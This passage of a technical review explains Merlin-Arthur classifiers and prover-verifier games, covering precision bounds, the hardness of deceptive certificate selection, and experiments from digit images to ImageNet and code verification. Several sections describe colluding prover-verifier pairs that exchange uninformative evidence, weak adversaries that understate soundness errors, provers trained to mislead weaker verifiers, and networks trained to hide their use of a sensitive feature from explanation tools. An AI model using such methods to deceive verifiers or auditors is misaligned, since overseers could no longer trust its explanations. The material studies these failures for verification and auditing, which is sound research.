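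2. **Treat the remaining certificates as one group.** At least 950 inputs of the class contain a certificate from this group. If Morgana is perfect, at most 10 inputs of the other class do, because she could fool Arthur on each of them. The ratio between the classes is therefore at most 10/950, or about 0.0105. For a weaker Morgana, the limit is s/(α·(1 − c)), because she may have missed some of these inputs.
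3. **Go from the group to single certificates.** For a single certificate, we want to know how common it is in the other class compared with its own. By the definition of κ, the average of this ratio is at most κ times the ratio for the whole group, which is about 0.105 here.
4. **Turn the ratio into a probability.** If a certificate occurs r times in the other class for every occurrence in its own, a random input that contains it belongs to the other class with probability r/(1 + r). This curve also bends downwards, so we can use the average ratio, and the probability is at most 0.095.
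5. **Add the losses.** The shortfall is at most 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145, so the average precision is at least 0.855.

If the classes differ in size, the proof must multiply the ratio in step 4 by their relative size. It then averages over the classes in proportion to their size, which cancels most of this correction and leaves only the B in the formula.

κ enters only at step 3. In step 2, a random input that contains any certificate from the group belongs to the right class with probability of at least 950/960, or 99%. Wäldchen distinguishes this precision of everything Arthur accepts, which follows directly from the two errors, from the average precision of what Merlin sends. With κ = 1, single certificates are on average as reliable as the group.

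### What the numbers give

The table keeps a completeness error of 0.05, a soundness error of 0.01 and balanced classes, where 1 bit would settle the class.

| κ | Precision at least, α = 1 | Information at least, α = 1 | Precision at least, α = 0.1 | Information at least, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits | 0.855 | 0.40 bits |
| 10 | 0.855 | 0.40 bits | 0.44 | none |
| 100 | 0.44 | none | 0.04 | none |

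When the guaranteed precision is below 0.5, the theorem no longer rules out certificates that occur equally often in both classes, so it doesn't guarantee that the selected features are informative. With these errors, this happens when κ/α is above about 78.

Since the formula depends only on κ/α, a Morgana with an α of 0.1 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in κ. It's easy to end up with such a Morgana. Suppose only one of the 9,908 possible certificates for an input in the Census data would fool Arthur. If Morgana tries 1,000 of them at random, she finds it about 10% of the time.

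A lower soundness error can make up for a large κ/α. At κ = 100 and α = 1, a soundness error of 0.0001 brings the bound back to 0.94. A lower completeness error doesn't help much, because even with c = 0 the bound at κ = 100 would be only 0.5.

For fish and fruit, both errors are 1/7, κ is 6 and α is 1, so the formula gives 0.36, while the true average precision is 0.5. With 99 kinds of each, it gives 0.49. No formula based on the same quantities could give a much higher bound in that case, so some dependence on κ is unavoidable. The bound is looser for the dataset of number pairs from the discussion of debate. There κ is 2, and the best code that shows Arthur one number at a time makes both errors 1/3, so the formula gives 1/6, but the precision is again 0.5.

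κ and α are generally impossible to compute for real data, so Wäldchen and colleagues assume that neither is extreme and test this assumption on handwritten digits.

### Conditions on the data

The theorems cover two classes and assume that each input has exactly one correct class. Real data can break this assumption. In the Census Income data, for example, some people have identical features but different incomes, though Wäldchen and colleagues report that this affects only 0.6% of the data. For such inputs, even the full set of features doesn't have precision 1, and Arthur can't classify both people correctly.

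The formula also uses the errors on the whole distribution of inputs, but developers can only measure errors on a test set. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore add a margin to each measured error. With 1,000 test inputs per class and a 5% risk that at least one margin is too small, the margin is √(ln(80)/2,000), or about 0.047. Test-set errors of 0.05 and 0.01 then become 0.097 and 0.057. For κ/α = 10, the guaranteed precision drops from 0.855 to 0.52.

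This margin is larger than necessary because it ignores that error rates near zero vary little between samples. An exact binomial calculation bounds the errors at about 0.07 and 0.02, which gives a precision of 0.76. Still, a small soundness error measured on a modest test set can guarantee much less precision than the formula gives.

A larger test set doesn't help if the test data differ systematically from the inputs the classifier will receive later. Suppose all the boat pictures in the data show water and none of the others do. Merlin can send water as evidence for a boat, and Morgana can't exploit this because the other pictures have no water. Water has precision 1 in these data, but if only 60% of real-world pictures with water show a boat, its real-world precision is 0.6.

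Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the bound for this case that subtracts the difference between the two shares, here 0.4. So when both errors are low, an odd certificate is either informative or a sign that the data misrepresent it. They consider this an advantage, because someone who sees water sent as evidence for a boat knows which pictures to look for.

### More than two classes

Turan and colleagues extend the bound to any number of classes by asking a separate yes/no question for each one, such as "is this a boat?". For that question, any other class Arthur names counts as "not a boat", which leaves two classes. The formula then applies, with the errors, κ, α and B measured for that question. A certificate is now a set of concepts, and an input contains it if the input matches the certificate's value for every concept in the set.

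Turan and colleagues also state that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an input. But Merlin sends sets of concepts, so the limit on κ is the number of possible sets. The red pictures from earlier are a counterexample if each red pixel counts as an active concept, because no picture has more than ten red pixels but κ is 252.

With ten equally common classes, 90% of inputs are not boats, so the answer to the yes/no question has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The formula guarantees some information only if the precision is above 0.9, because H(0.9) is also 0.47. With the errors from the table and κ/α = 1, the precision is at least 0.94 as before, which guarantees only 0.14 bits. With κ/α = 10, the guaranteed precision is 0.85, so the formula guarantees no information.

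With 1,000 equally common classes, as in the image benchmark ImageNet-1k, the precision has to be above 0.999. A completeness error of 0.1% on either side of the question makes this impossible. Turan and colleagues note that class imbalance weakens the bound. They use the bound to motivate measuring completeness and soundness, but don't calculate it in their experiments. They also point out that the separate bounds don't combine into a guarantee about Arthur's final choice among all the classes.

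## What the bound leaves hard to compute or to estimate

The bound is easy to calculate once developers have all the quantities in it. They can get the class imbalance by counting labels and the completeness error by running Merlin and Arthur on test data. The soundness error, the relative success rate α and the asymmetric feature correlation κ are harder to get, because each depends on the result of a search that may be infeasible.

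### Searching for a certificate that fools Arthur

Arthur is sound on an input if no certificate that the rules permit makes him name a wrong class. One certificate is enough to show that he isn't, and anyone can confirm it by running Arthur once. But finding such a certificate is NP-hard if Arthur is a ReLU network. The proof can reuse vertex cover, the problem of touching every line in a graph with k points:

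1. Make one feature for each point, and take the input with every feature on.
2. Let Arthur read hidden features as 0, and permit certificates of at most k features.
3. Build Arthur so that he names the wrong class if every line has at least one end among the features he sees, and otherwise answers "don't know".

Morgana can fool this Arthur exactly when k points touch every line. Her task is like finding a counterfactual, except that she may only hide features. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI* reviews the known results and concludes that counterfactuals are hard to compute in many cases, and under certain assumptions hard even to approximate.

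The opposite claim, that Arthur is sound on an input, must hold for every permitted certificate. Like a claim of sufficiency, it has no known short proof for general networks. A solver could try to prove it with one yes/no variable per feature to record whether Arthur sees that feature. This is the type of computation that the Merlin-Arthur classifier avoids, but developers would need it only once per test input, not for every decision they explain later. They would have to count each timeout as a success for Morgana.

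If there are few permitted certificates, Morgana can simply try them all. The table shows how quickly the number grows.

| Permitted certificates | Number per input |
|---|---|
| One of 14 Census features | 14 |
| Up to seven of 14 Census features | 9,908 |
| A 10-by-10 square from a 28-by-28 picture | 361 |
| Any ten pixels from the same picture | about 2 × 10^22 |
| Any 32 of 10,000 concepts | about 4 × 10^92 |

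For the Census data, Morgana has to try sets of fewer than seven features as well as sets of seven, because three features may fool Arthur even if he is no longer fooled after seeing four more. Trying all 9,908 sets on 10,000 test inputs takes about 99 million runs of Arthur, which is manageable because the network Wäldchen and colleagues used has only about 23,000 parameters. At a million runs per second, trying every set of ten pixels on a single picture would take hundreds of millions of years. The last row corresponds to the ImageNet experiments of Turan and colleagues, so moving from pixels to concepts makes the certificates easier to read but doesn't make an exhaustive search possible.

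Developers can choose a smaller family of certificates, such as squares. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the restriction applies to both Merlin and Morgana. It can reduce completeness, though, since a 10-by-10 square may not show enough of a digit to identify it.

### Comparing Morgana with Merlin

When an exhaustive search is impossible, developers measure soundness against the Morgana they have. Her success rate is never higher than the true soundness error, so a weak Morgana makes Arthur look more sound than he is. Running several different Morganas and counting every success brings the measurement closer to the true error, but doesn't show how large the remaining gap is.

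The bound corrects for this by dividing the soundness error by α. But to measure α, developers need to know which inputs contain a certificate that Morgana could have used and missed. They can find some by recording every certificate that Merlin successfully sends for boats, then looking for island pictures that contain one. Morgana's success rate on those pictures gives a partial estimate of α. Developers could also give her the recorded list so that she never misses a certificate on it.

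This only works if the same certificate occurs in more than one input. Turan and colleagues point out that in dense numerical encodings, such as those from the image-text model CLIP, certificates almost never recur exactly. The recorded list would then match almost nothing. Finding no match doesn't show that α is high, because a test set is tiny compared with the range of inputs the classifier may receive.

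α has a proven lower bound when Morgana tries certificates at random. If an input has K permitted certificates and only one of them fools Arthur, she finds it in n tries with a probability of about n/K, as long as n is much smaller than K. (Wäldchen and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as K/n, which would mean that her chance falls with more tries.) For sets of ten pixels, a million tries guarantee an α of only about 4 × 10^−17, and dividing the soundness error by that makes the bound useless.

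So in practice the case for a large α is a plausibility argument. Wäldchen and colleagues recommend giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's, for example one with more search steps or starting points. They expect that in most real data, the rest of the picture only weakly affects how hard a certificate is to find. Turan and colleagues use the same type of network for both selectors and call this heuristic evidence that α isn't tiny.

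The subset-sum dataset shows why giving Merlin and Morgana equal algorithms may not be enough, since only Morgana has to find the right pixels in a crowded picture. Something similar could happen in ordinary photographs if one class has plain backgrounds and the other has cluttered ones, because a network trained to find a small object on a blank wall may well miss it on a full desk.

It is safer to give Morgana a clear advantage, for example by pairing a Morgana optimiser with a Merlin network, which can only use what it learned from the training data. When Wäldchen and colleagues tried this, the bound became pessimistic. A pessimistic bound is better than an optimistic one, but it may be too weak for developers to use.

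### How large κ might be

Developers can't compute κ for real data, but they can use its general upper limit, the number of certificates that a single input can contain. Wäldchen's blog post *Interactive Classification 3* gives this limit as about d² for a text of d words when a certificate is any run of consecutive words. The exact number for 100 words is 5,050. If a certificate can be any set of pixels, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and κ can too. In a version of the red-pixel dataset with 784 pixels per picture, half of them red in each picture of one class, κ is about 10^234.

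For small families of certificates, developers can use this limit in place of κ and avoid all assumptions. Suppose they permit only the 361 squares, so that Morgana can try them all and α is at least 1. With balanced classes and a completeness error of 0.05, a guaranteed precision of 0.85 requires a soundness error of at most 0.0003. If Morgana fails on all N test inputs of a class, the true error is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Establishing the 0.0003 limit therefore requires her to fail on all of about 10,000 test inputs per class. For the 100-word texts, the number is about 140,000. The standard MNIST test set has about 1,000 pictures of each digit.

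Anyone who can't meet these requirements has to assume that κ is much smaller than its limit, which Wäldchen expects to be true of real datasets. He and his colleagues give two reasons why a large κ might still do no harm. First, Merlin and Arthur have to learn their strategy from training data and apply it to new inputs, which rules out intricate sets of pixels that only work on the training images. Second, a group of certificates that exploits κ may be too hard to find.

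The first reason is weaker when the group follows a simple rule. Suppose an email filter has 1,000 normal messages, each with a rare word that no other normal message contains, and 1,000 spam messages, one of which contains all these rare words to confuse filters. Merlin can send the rare word from a normal message, and Arthur can learn that rare words indicate normal mail. For spam, Merlin sends a suspicious link.

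Arthur then always classifies correctly with Merlin, and Morgana can fool him on only one spam message in 1,000. Yet every rare word occurs once in each class, so its precision is 0.5, and κ is at least 1,000. The rule "rare words mean normal mail" is simple enough to generalize to new messages. Deleting the one stuffed message would raise the precision of every rare word to 1, so the harm depends on whether the recipient is willing to ignore such outliers.

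### Why deceptive certificates can be hard to find

In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen studies the second reason. He treats Merlin and Arthur as a malicious pair who want high completeness and soundness while exchanging certificates that carry no information about the class. He models the dataset as a graph and reduces from densest-k-subgraph, the NP-hard problem of choosing k points in a graph so that as many lines as possible connect them.

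The following dataset illustrates the reduction. Each line of the graph has its own shape, and a certificate is a single shape or sign.

- Class A has two pictures for each line, showing only that line's shape.
- Class B has one picture for each point, showing the shapes of all the lines that end there. It also has enough pictures without shapes to make the classes equal in size.
- Every picture also contains an honest sign of its class, so Merlin always has something to send.

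Each shape occurs in two pictures of each class, so its precision is 0.5. If Arthur accepts a shape as evidence for class A, Morgana can fool him on the pictures for the two points at the ends of that shape's line. A pair that must limit her to k pictures can therefore only choose lines that run between k points. To deceive as much as possible, they need the k points with the most lines between them.

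For example, take a graph with eight points. Four are all joined to each other by six lines, and the other four form a ring with four lines. Each class then has 20 pictures. If the pair can tolerate four successes for Morgana, a soundness error of 0.2, they should use the first group. Merlin can then send uninformative shapes for 12 of the 20 pictures in class A, which lowers the average precision in that class to 0.7. With the ring, he could do so for only eight pictures, and the precision would be 0.8. The better group is obvious here, but no known efficient method finds the best one in every large graph.

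If l lines run between the chosen points and the graph has L lines in total, the precision in class A falls by l/(2L). The published proof gives this loss as l/2, which can't be right, because three lines would make it more than 1. The missing division by L doesn't affect the result, because L is fixed for any given dataset, so the ranking of the pair's options and the ratios between them stay the same.

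Computing κ is a separate problem, and it is easy for this dataset. κ is the largest average number of lines per point within any group of points, which is 3 in the example. A standard network-flow algorithm finds it quickly for any graph. The pair's problem is hard because the limit on Morgana's successes fixes the size of the group they can use.

### How much protection the hardness gives

A malicious pair might settle for something close to the best deception. Wäldchen shows that, if the Dense-vs-Random conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of m^(1/8−ε) of the best, where m is the number of possible certificates and ε is any positive number. The conjecture, which is unproven, is that for certain sizes and densities no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one with an unusually dense group of points hidden in it. For a graph with n points, it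 rules out a factor of n^(1/4−ε). Each line in the graph is a certificate and there are fewer than n² lines, so n^(1/4) is at least m^(1/8).

Wäldchen also considers a pair who fix a target amount of deception and try to minimize the soundness error. The proof reduces Min-k-Union, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible, to this problem. Each set stands for a certificate, and its elements are the pictures of the other class that contain that certificate. If there are N sets, using k uninformative certificates lowers the precision by k/(2N), so the target should be k/(2N). The published proof uses a target twice as large, which would make Merlin choose 2k sets, but correcting the target repairs the reduction.

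Wäldchen acknowledges that these results concern the worst case, so deception may still be easy in a particular dataset. In the dataset of fish and fruit, the pair only have to notice the two crowded pictures, and in the email example, only the stuffed message. κ weakens the bound most in datasets like these because a single input contains a whole group of certificates, which also makes the group easy to find.

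The theorem is also limited by how small its factor, m^(1/8), is. With 500,000 kinds of fish and as many kinds of fruit, there are a million certificates, and a deceptive pair can lower the precision to 0.5 with a soundness error of about two in a million. The factor is only 5.6 in this case, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient method that always achieves at least a sixth of the greatest possible loss, which would be a loss of 0.08 at the same soundness error. For a given soundness error, the possible loss grows in proportion to m, much faster than the factor does.

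Hardness also protects only against people who have to search for a dense group of points. A supplier who designs the dataset can hide such a group in it and use it without searching. If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture holds, nobody else could efficiently tell that the group was there.

The guarantee is therefore strongest when deceptive certificates are hard for Merlin and Arthur to find, but certificates that fool Arthur are easy for Morgana to find. No general principle ensures this combination. Merlin and Arthur can also spread the computation for their search over all of training, while Morgana has to search again for every test input.

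### What the assumption rests on

Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α are both moderate. They test this by calculating the bound for handwritten digits under this assumption and comparing it with the precision of Merlin's certificates, which they estimate by finding the pictures that contain them. The bound stays below the estimate, which they take as evidence for the assumption, though they want more extensive tests on other datasets.

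The result is fairly weak evidence about κ itself, because a large κ allows uninformative certificates with small errors but doesn't guarantee them. It suggests that Merlin and Arthur didn't exploit κ in these experiments, but κ could still be large. The test also needs data simple enough to measure precision directly, which is where the bound is least necessary.

No later work seems to have estimated either quantity on real data. For ImageNet, Turan and colleagues (2026) would need 1,000 values of each, one per class, and they state that neither can in general be estimated from data. They interpret their soundness figures as robustness against the Morgana they trained.

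## Measured performance, from digit images to ImageNet

Wäldchen and colleagues compared their bound with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, using 2 and 4 in one experiment and 6 and 9 in another. They also used the Census data, mainly to see whether Merlin can hide a sensitive attribute. Turan and colleagues later applied the game to photographs and measured completeness and soundness, but not precision.

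### Two digits at a time

Wäldchen and colleagues used a small convolutional network as Arthur and let each selector show it at most k pixels. They varied k and compared three pairs of selectors: two optimisers, two U-Nets, and a U-Net as Merlin with an optimiser as Morgana.

The estimated precision of a certificate is the share of MNIST pictures containing it that show the same digit as the original. One of Merlin's certificates for a 4 occurred in 13 pictures, all of them 4s, and one for a 2 occurred in 16, all of them 2s. These counts give only a rough estimate for a single certificate, since one with a precision of 0.8 would still give 13 out of 13 about 5% of the time. Averaging over many certificates helps, but larger certificates occur in fewer pictures. If only the original picture contains a certificate, the estimate is 1 whatever the true precision.

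The bound came closest to the estimate for large masks, where this problem is also greatest. For small masks it fell far below the estimate. Wäldchen and colleagues found that Arthur then tends to recognise only one of the two digits. This helps him, because Morgana can't fool him on any picture of a 6 if he never answers "9". But the bound uses the completeness error of the worse class. If Arthur names every 6 but only 30% of the 9s, he is right on 65% of the pictures, yet the guaranteed precision can't exceed 0.3, even if every certificate Merlin sends has precision 1. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest a training penalty that keeps completeness equal in the two classes.

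The bound was tightest when both selectors used the same method. Across the ten training runs, the results varied a lot for small masks and little for large ones.

With five digits, 1 to 5, they also measured how much of Arthur's success came from a code, in which Merlin's choice of certificate itself signals the digit. Knowing only that a picture contains Merlin's certificate leaves some uncertainty about its digit. If Arthur is less uncertain than that, the extra information must come from Merlin's choice. For example, suppose the certificate alone leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, out of 2.32 for five equally common digits, and Arthur is wrong only 5% of the time. Fano's inequality, which uses the error rate to set an upper limit on Arthur's remaining uncertainty, gives a limit of 0.39 bits. Merlin's choice must therefore carry at least 1.1 bits.

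Without Morgana, this information kept Arthur's error low at small mask sizes. With Morgana and a soundness error below 5%, the information fell to zero and Arthur's error rose. This is desirable because a few pixels often can't identify a digit.

### Concepts in place of pixels

The Neural Concept Verifier keeps the three players but changes what Merlin and Morgana select. A pretrained network, the concept extractor, first turns the picture into a list of numbers that stand for concepts. This network stays fixed during the game. Merlin and Morgana each pick a few entries from the list, and Arthur sees only those.

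Turan and colleagues used two extractors. The first, Neural Concept Binder, describes a scene object by object. They used it for CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, two sets of computer-rendered scenes with three and seven classes, respectively. Each class is defined by a rule such as "contains a small cube and a small metal sphere". The selectors pick 12 of 64 entries.

The second extractor uses CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. Turan and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases from a large collection of web captions and scored each picture against each phrase. The selectors pick 32 of the 10,000 scores. They used this extractor for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), ImageNet-1k (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and COCOLogic (photographs whose classes follow logical rules about their content).

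The table gives average percentages over 20 training runs for CLEVR-Hans and 10 for the other datasets. The ordinary classifier is a standard image network that takes the whole image as input. It is ResNet-18 for CLEVR-Hans and ResNet-50 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, accuracy | Pixel game, completeness | Pixel game, soundness | Concept game, completeness | Concept game, soundness |
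|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 99.99 | 98.9 | 100.00 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 99.88 | 97.9 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 96.31 | 83.3 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0 | 35.1 | 99.65 | 67.0 | 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 | 97.70 | 75.4 | 97.87 |

The pixel game works on the rendered scenes and fails on the photographs, partly because the masks covered a smaller share of each photograph. The selectors could show 1,500 of 16,384 pixels (about 9%) on CLEVR-Hans, but only 32 of 1,024 (3%) on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 of 50,176 (2%) on ImageNet. The pixel game also started from the smaller ResNet-18 on every dataset.

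A mask of 32 concepts hides much less than a mask of 32 pixels, because each concept score is CLIP's summary of the whole picture, while 32 pixels are a tiny part of it. The tasks in the two versions therefore differ, and the gap between 15.3% and 83.3% is partly due to this difference in what a certificate may contain.

The concept game beats ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but the advantage seems to come from CLIP, which had already learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures. Before the game starts, Turan and colleagues train Arthur on all 10,000 scores, and he reaches 86.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet, higher than ResNet-50 on both. The game then lowers his accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 points on ImageNet.

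The same caution applies to the comparison with concept bottleneck models, which also predict the class from concepts but have no selectors. They reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a linear classifier and 79.3% with a nonlinear one. However, they used a sparse version of the CLIP encoding. Arthur reached 86.0% on the full scores, so the sparse encoding alone lost much accuracy. On ImageNet, both models did slightly better than the concept game, with 68.6% and 69.0%.

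A reader would prefer an explanation with 4 concepts to one with 32, but completeness fell when fewer concepts were used. On ImageNet validation images, it was 56.0% with 4 concepts, 61.0% with 8, 64.6% with 16 and 69.0% with 64. On CIFAR-100, it was 81.8% with 16 concepts, close to the result for 32. With 8 concepts, it averaged 71.2% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so at least one run must have scored far below the mean.

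Training on concepts was also faster than training on the pixel game, taking about 20 minutes instead of 1.3 days on CIFAR-100 and 5 hours instead of 3 days on ImageNet. These times exclude computing the concept scores.

### How much the soundness figures are worth

An Arthur who always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness, so the pixel game's 96.3% soundness on CIFAR-100 is unimpressive given its completeness of 15.3%. Soundness does, however, limit how often Arthur can name a wrong class from Merlin's certificates. Morgana could send the same certificates, so the best possible Morgana succeeds on at least the pictures where he does so. If the measured soundness error of 3.7% were the true one, Arthur would name a wrong class from Merlin's certificates on at most 3.7% of pictures. He names the right class on 15.3%, so he would be right at least 80% of the time when he names a class,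 and he would say "don't know" on the remaining pictures.

The same argument makes the concept game's ImageNet result, a soundness error of 0.06% and a completeness of 67.0%, look too good. If Morgana found every way to fool Arthur, he would name a wrong class on at most 6 pictures in 10,000 and answer "don't know" on nearly all of the third he doesn't classify correctly. That would be remarkable, since he got 23% of the pictures wrong before the game, when he could see every score.

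Turan and colleagues' table doesn't separate wrong answers from "don't know", but anyone with the trained networks could count the wrong answers in one pass over the test images. If Merlin's certificates lead Arthur to name a wrong class on more than 0.06% of those images, Morgana is missing misleading certificates that Merlin finds while trying to help.

Turan and colleagues' Morgana may also be weak because it is a network, the type that tended to diverge in the digit experiments. It can clearly fool an Arthur that has not trained against it. When they trained Arthur on Merlin's loss alone, soundness was 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. Giving Morgana's loss even a small weight in training brought soundness back to nearly the levels in the table, and completeness hardly changed. However, the test used the same type of opponent that Arthur trained against.

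None of the percentages in the table is a precision. Turan and colleagues also didn't calculate the bound in these runs, and they say they don't claim certified guarantees. This was realistically unavoidable for ImageNet, since κ and α are unknown and exact CLIP scores almost never recur, but perhaps not for CLEVR-Hans. Its encodings are discrete and short, and they consider the bound easiest to evaluate for such encodings. A comparison there would have been the first beyond digits and Census records.

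### Shortcuts in the training data

CLEVR-Hans also has a version in which an irrelevant attribute is correlated with a class in the training and validation pictures but not in the test pictures. For example, grey cubes may appear mostly with one class in training and validation. A model that relies on this correlation does well in validation and worse in the test. Turan and colleagues mixed different shares of clean pictures, which lack the correlation, into the data. The table shows accuracy in percent on the clean test pictures.

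| Clean pictures in training | CLEVR-Hans3: linear | CLEVR-Hans3: nonlinear | CLEVR-Hans3: concept game | CLEVR-Hans7: linear | CLEVR-Hans7: nonlinear | CLEVR-Hans7: concept game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| 1% (105 pictures) | 91.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 85.4 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| 5% (525 pictures) | 93.3 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| 20% (2,100 pictures) | 93.5 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

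According to the paper's text, the concept game had the highest test accuracy in every setting, but the paper's table shows the nonlinear model without selectors scoring higher on CLEVR-Hans3 with no clean pictures, at 95.0% against 94.2%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the game seems to have given no clear benefit there. The game's accuracy fell 5.2 points from validation to test, compared with 3.7 for the nonlinear model. On CLEVR-Hans7 the game scored 1.5 points higher than the nonlinear model but still lost 6.2 points from validation to test.

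The theory predicts this, because Morgana can't exploit a shortcut that occurs with only one class, like the water in the boat pictures. But with 105 clean pictures, the concept game's drop from validation to test on CLEVR-Hans3 shrank from 5.2 to 2.3 points, while the nonlinear model's grew slightly, from 3.7 to 4.3. This fits the idea that Morgana needs only a few counterexamples to discourage reliance on a shortcut, though Turan and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately. With 20% clean pictures, the concept game's advantage over the nonlinear model shrinks to 0.7 points on both datasets.

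### Trusting the extractor

Certificates are readable when they consist of concepts instead of pixels. For "cowboy hat", the concepts that Merlin selected most often were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For "slot machine", they were "slots", "bet", "customizable", "odds" and "bingo". "Fedora" and "rodeo" appeared in about 30 of the 32 cowboy-hat pictures that Turan and colleagues examined. They chose these classes as clear examples and say that the quality of the concepts varies over the 1,000 classes. Even a clear class can have odd entries, such as "yen" among the five most frequent concepts for "candle".

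But a concept score is harder to check than pixels. Anyone can look at the picture and confirm that the pixels Merlin sends are there, but a recipient who gets a high score for "rodeo" has to trust that CLIP measures something like a rodeo. The picture may show only a hat, and CLIP may give "rodeo" a high score because hats and rodeos often share captions. Finding out which parts of the picture caused the score requires explaining a large neural network, which the game was supposed to avoid.

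The extractor may also have done most of the classification already. Turan and colleagues didn't remove class names from the vocabulary, so "candle" is available as a concept for the class "candle". They point out that neither Merlin nor Arthur receives the label, and that choosing an informative set from 10,000 scores is still a real task. That is true, but a high score on "candle" explains very little about why a picture was classified as a candle.

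So some of the trust does move to the extractor. Morgana can choose which scores Arthur sees, but she can't alter the picture to produce misleading scores, so the measured soundness covers Arthur's errors but not CLIP's. Turan and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. Noisy or entangled concepts can lower both accuracy and readability, and a system built on CLIP inherits some of its biases. They also cite work showing that such concepts can differ from what experts mean by the same words, even when the classifier built on them performs well.

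The object-based extractor is easier to check. For CLEVR-Hans, the system can show a reconstruction of each object Merlin selected, and a person can compare it with the scene.

### Evidence for language models

Language models raise a similar problem when they answer questions from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds relevant passages for the model to answer from, but nothing forces the model to use them. *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's web page explaining a research paper of the same name, gives the example of a system that answers nine out of ten questions correctly. A person still has to check all ten answers because nothing marks the wrong one.

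*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the three-player game. Arthur is the language model that writes the answer, Merlin supplies helpful evidence, and Morgana supplies misleading context. Arthur trains on questions without knowing where the context came from. The aim is for the model's answers to depend on the evidence it was given. Parcalabescu describes two uses, checking whether a model used a document and training a model to use it.

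Soundness means something different for documents than for digit images. In the digit game, both selectors can only show genuine parts of the same picture, but a misleading text passage can be false. A model that faithfully repeats a false passage has used its evidence as intended, yet a test that counts only correct answers would penalise it for being wrong. Developers who measure soundness on text therefore have to decide whether Arthur should detect false passages or only refuse to go beyond what he has been shown.

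Other work lets the prover write its own messages instead of selecting parts of the input. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) put several prover-verifier games into one framework and compare what each could prove with idealised players. The Merlin-Arthur classifier corresponds to the class MA. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, the questions an algorithm can decide with polynomial memory, as does their own protocol, in which one prover and the verifier exchange many messages. Two provers who can't talk to each other while the verifier questions them could prove even more.

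Hammond and Adam-Day first tried these protocols on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. They used 10,000 random graphs with about ten points each, and limited the number of layers in the verifier's network so that it could not solve the problem alone. With the many-message protocol, the verifier learned to give nearly perfect answers on valid cases. Debate, the two-prover protocol and the single-message game of Anil and colleagues brought no improvement.

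Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the problem itself. An easy strategy is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, but a verifier that sends no messages can't do this. The prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to check the answers.

For some problems, the verifier doesn't have to learn anything. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) presents MERLIN-BENCH, which tests language-model agents as provers on problems from complexity theory. One protocol proves that two graphs have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs have the same structure, the prover can only guess, so it passes 20 rounds less than once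 in a million attempts. This holds for any prover that can't see the verifier's random choices.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's second experiment, which was closer to practical use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its description. For each programming problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug changed only seven characters. The larger GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Both models are now well behind the best systems. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned them over eight rounds, using only the conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

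Every protocol improved modestly on a verifier trained without a prover. The many-message protocols with one and two provers did best, with gains of around 11%. A second measure, meant to capture rare but consistent failures, was the number of test items the verifier got wrong in all ten runs. Most protocols did significantly better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the two-prover protocol did best.

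The 11% gain depends on a poorly trained baseline, though. The lone verifier began by accepting too few programs, and because the training data included only its correct verdicts, each round made it reject more. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true label during training, its average accuracy rose sharply, while the protocols' averages changed little and some fell. The change reduced consistent failures in every protocol and particularly helped debate.

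These protocols aim at a correct verdict. The prover writes its own text to persuade the verifier, so high accuracy doesn't show that any part of the program determined the outcome, and the precision bound doesn't apply. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that learned provers and verifiers lack the guarantees of the proofs that inspired them, and that the method shouldn't be taken to guarantee safety. They also note that this training partly teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it could use on people.

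## What an outside auditor can conclude from a supplied explanation

An auditor often has to judge explanations from a company that doesn't want her to find problems. Suppose a company hires only men and attaches an explanation to each decision. It controls the software that produces the explanations, so it can adjust that software until the explanations look harmless.

A company can easily train a network to hide its use of a feature from standard explanation tools. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a network on the Census data to tell men from women, as a stand-in for a company that hires by sex. The network made no mistakes, and six popular tools for scoring feature importance all ranked "sex" highest. They then trained a new network for each tool, penalizing the score that the tool gave to "sex". These networks were still right about 98% of the time, but "sex" no longer stood out in the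 scores. A network that never received "sex" was right only 75% of the time, so the new networks must still have relied on it.

### Hiding "sex" from the certificate

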